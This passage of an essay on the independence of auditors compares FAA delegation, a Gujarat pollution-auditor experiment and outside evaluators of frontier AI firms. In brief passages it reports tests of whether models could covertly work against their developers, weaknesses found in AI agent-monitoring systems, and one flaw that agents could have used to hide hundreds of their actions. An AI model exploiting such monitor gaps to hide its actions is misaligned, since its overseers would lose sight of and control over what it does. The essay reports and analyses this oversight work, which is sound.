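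Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, and the FAA approves the individual employees who act on its behalf. Supervisors who interfere with those employees face fines. The FAA must also check assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates decisions on critical design features. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act reported that Boeing had reduced managers' opportunities to retaliate against the employees who act for the FAA, but that managers could still do so through pay and furloughs.

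### Auditors whom the factory chooses and pays

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many polluting factories had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on a two-year trial of a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly chose 233 of 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat for the new system. The other 240 went on choosing and paying their own auditors.

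In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of real measurements. Independent technical teams revisited some plants without warning and repeated the auditors' readings. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the technical teams' readings.

Audits under the old system gave almost no information about whether a plant was clean. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine airborne matter), but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. If no clean plant received a bad report, auditors passed 88% of the plants that broke the limit and all of those that met it. A pass therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 1.13 and raised the chance that a plant was clean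 only from 41% to 44%.

Auditors in the old system reported false passes in 29% of their readings across all the pollutants. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report one, which implies a rate of about 6%. Some auditing firms worked in both systems at once and reported more honestly in the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people.

The plants' emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average compared with the other group. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

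The experiment cannot show which part of the new system produced the results, because random assignment, central payment, the fixed fee and the repeat measurements all began together. The reward for accuracy came a year later, but its effect is also hard to isolate, because by then the auditors had had time to learn that their readings really were being checked. A regulator could let factories pay their own auditors if the repeat measurements alone were enough, but adding those measurements would achieve little if central payment was essential.

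A related experiment that the same researchers published in 2018 suggests that more frequent visits are not enough. Inspectors visited randomly chosen plants in Gujarat about twice as often as usual, but compliance improved only slightly. The regulator had already used its own judgement to find the worst offenders, and the extra visits mostly went to plants where it had less to gain.

In laboratory studies, a flat fee did not stop people from favouring their clients. The Gujarat auditors may have responded better because another technician could repeat their measurements. A second opinion is much harder to use as a check on whether pilots will react in four seconds, or whether an AI model will behave well next year.

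### The terms on which AI companies admit evaluators

Outside evaluators of AI depend on the developer for access to unreleased models, internal records and people who can explain them. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that they often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models know about biology, agreed to five working days of access to OpenAI's Astra but received four. According to the independence standard that SecureBio follows, an evaluation often needs at least 20.

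Some developers also control what evaluators publish. METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post about the model GPT-5.6 Sol.

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, with access like that of employees. Anthropic's first partner was Accenture, a consulting firm that also has a business agreement to promote the use of Anthropic's tools. NPR reported that the companies did not address the potential conflict of interest in their press releases. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. The table draws on thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes many of the terms.

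| Assessor | Task at OpenAI | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | One training run, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own tests of whether models follow their developers' intentions | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
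| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings to help monitor and correct training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

None of the four has the general access of an employee. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them can read the company's internal messages and only two seem able to talk to staff. She thinks talking to employees matters because it helps assessors find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these arrangements, that assessors can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

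Apollo can't publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Under such a rule, an assessor who heard about the ten-second simulator test from a Boeing engineer could have investigated it, but couldn't have published it on the engineer's word alone. However, Apollo may report that OpenAI declined to confirm a statement, so readers can draw conclusions from the refusal.

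Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) makes similar criticisms and discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. The magazine therefore has a stake too, but several of the terms it criticises come from the assessors' own announcements.

### Whether outside evaluations change anything

Even brief visits have uncovered problems that developers had missed. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that in March 2026 one METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors AI agents inside Anthropic and found several previously unknown weaknesses. That summer, METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research each sent one person to examine OpenAI's monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes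 one weakness they found, which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards it was using. METR and Redwood had not verified the repairs, and the public received only a summary of their 61-page report.

METR's longest assessment, at Anthropic, lasted about 11 weeks. In November it estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors might welcome faster progress shortly before a share sale, but they would be less pleased to learn that the company's risk report was inaccurate. METR depended on Anthropic for access, but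 it published both conclusions, including the one that contradicted the company.

Readers cannot check METR's reasoning, though. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR acknowledged that the public therefore had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up. Both reasons are plausible, but readers still have to take someone's word on this question. Taking METR's instead of Anthropic's is an improvement if METR is less biased.

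Finding a danger does little good if the company ignores it. For the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 1,120 findings from 449 reports and judged that 179 revealed a significant risk. For 154 of these (86%), they found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly linked to the finding.

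The true share of ignored findings could be much lower, because a company that quietly fixed a flaw without crediting the evaluator would count as not responding. But outsiders cannot tell whether a company fixed a flaw quietly or not at all. The researchers also found a government policy response to only 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one of those responses was binding. In Gujarat, by contrast, the auditors' reports went to a regulator that could shut a factory down.

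### Who assesses the assessors

Evaluators have tried to set their own rules for independence. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of evaluation organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, according to Transluce's *Governance*. In December 2025 the forum published AEF-1, a standard with a checklist on which evaluators disclose their access and conflicts of interest.

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about assessors who work inside companies, calls for stricter terms. Under these terms, evaluators should have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings. They should have the same access as highly privileged employees, talk privately to relevant staff and control what they write, except that companies may remove narrowly defined secrets. Accenture's other work with Anthropic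 seems to conflict with the condition on other business. OpenAI's November agreements, which Transluce itself and other organisations accepted, fall well short of the condition on access.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman doubts that the forum's members are independent at all. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces money from wealthy investors in AI companies to charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, and from those charities to evaluators. Staff also move between all three. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil companies' investors funded the bodies that judged oil companies.

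After people involved in the forum answered him by pointing to AEF-1, Bak-Coleman (2026) reviewed the standard in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. He objects that its question about whether evaluators work for the company "simultaneously" misses people who have just left it or hope to join it. One member of METR's team at Anthropic was discussing a job there during the assessment, yet the answer to that question was "No". A former OpenAI employee who joined METR contributed to a report that covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist did not mention his previous job. AEF-1 also requires evaluators to disclose a stake held by a rival of the company they assess, but it does not bar a rival from controlling them. Anthropic, for instance, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire now assesses OpenAI.

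The gaps look real and easy to close. Scientific journals routinely ask about past interests, and *PNAS*, which Bak-Coleman cites as an example, asks about the previous 48 months. His examples are weaker evidence that the ties changed any findings. The checklist missed the conflict created by the job discussions, but METR did not hide it, since Bak-Coleman's source is METR's own disclosures. METR has also disclosed that its access to unreleased models and free computing gives it a reason to stay on good terms with AI companies. It says it takes no other payment from them and that it now has a policy on conflicts of interest.

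Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators in the Hugging Face investigation is married to a man who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation ended. That answers the charge that he was on the board during the investigation, but under a stricter rule it would also matter when he and OpenAI began discussing the post.

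### Audit laws and other ways to pay

Illinois has gone further than voluntary standards with SB 315, which requires the largest AI developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit" of their compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks. The developers hire their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did. A favourable audit would show that a company had complied with the law, but not that its safety framework was strict enough.

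In September 2026, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they agreed to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices. OpenAI said its November agreements support that commitment, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A company that judges for itself whether its assessor is independent can meet such a pledge without giving up much control.

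Several American proposals would have the government license private organisations to certify AI developers. Connecticut has approved a trial with up to five of them, whose certificates would help companies in court. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would usually choose and pay these organisations, and recommends compulsory liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. This could work well for common harms, where claims soon expose bad judgement. It is less promising for rare catastrophes, because an insurer has no more experience of them than a developer does and would probably cap its payouts.

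*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that companies pay assessors through a common fund, like the pool in Gujarat. It compares the fund to Germany's technical inspection associations, the first of which grew out of a group that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded after a fatal boiler explosion in 1865. Industry money can evidently support inspection if no single company controls it. But a common fund would not stop an AI company from refusing access to an assessor it disliked, so it would also need rules about who chooses the assessor and what the assessor may see.

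*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor has taken on trust. At the first level, which Brundage and colleagues describe as the peak of current practice, auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception, but nobody yet knows how to carry out audits at the top two levels. Brundage and colleagues also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry, and a body to oversee the auditors. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every three months, and a way to take serious unresolved concerns to the board and eventually the government.

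### What independence costs

An assessor without ties to the developer often knows much less than an insider, as the outside reviewers of DeepMind's safety case found. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days at OpenAI and could not query the model involved. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which often made mistakes. A company engineer might have worked faster and more accurately, but would have had a stronger motive to find a reassuring answer.

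Outsiders who see a company's secrets can carry them to rivals, and METR works with several competing companies. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away and temporarily restricting where they can work next. Each measure protects the developer but may make evaluators less willing to do the work, or less able to do it well.

Independent evaluators have biases too. An organisation that hopes to be invited back has a reason to be lenient, while one whose donors fear an AI catastrophe may have a reason to find danger. These pressures may not cancel out, and outsiders can't easily measure either. Using several evaluators helps if they make different mistakes. But NPR puts the number of evaluation organisations worldwide at only a few dozen, and many of the American ones share donors, former colleagues and ideas. The same small group of people also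 writes much of the research on how to oversee AI companies. Casper, for instance, led the Belfer study, signed the forum's letter and helped to write both the audit proposal and the embedded assessment proposal.

Robin Bloomfield, one of the DeepMind reviewers, told NPR that people with enough expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. *PNAS* uses a 48-month window for disclosure, which is reasonable, but a ban covering the same period would now exclude nearly everyone who has worked at a leading AI company since the release of ChatGPT. Congress faced a similar shortage after the 737 MAX crashes. It left Boeing's engineers in their role but made it illegal for their managers to pressure them.
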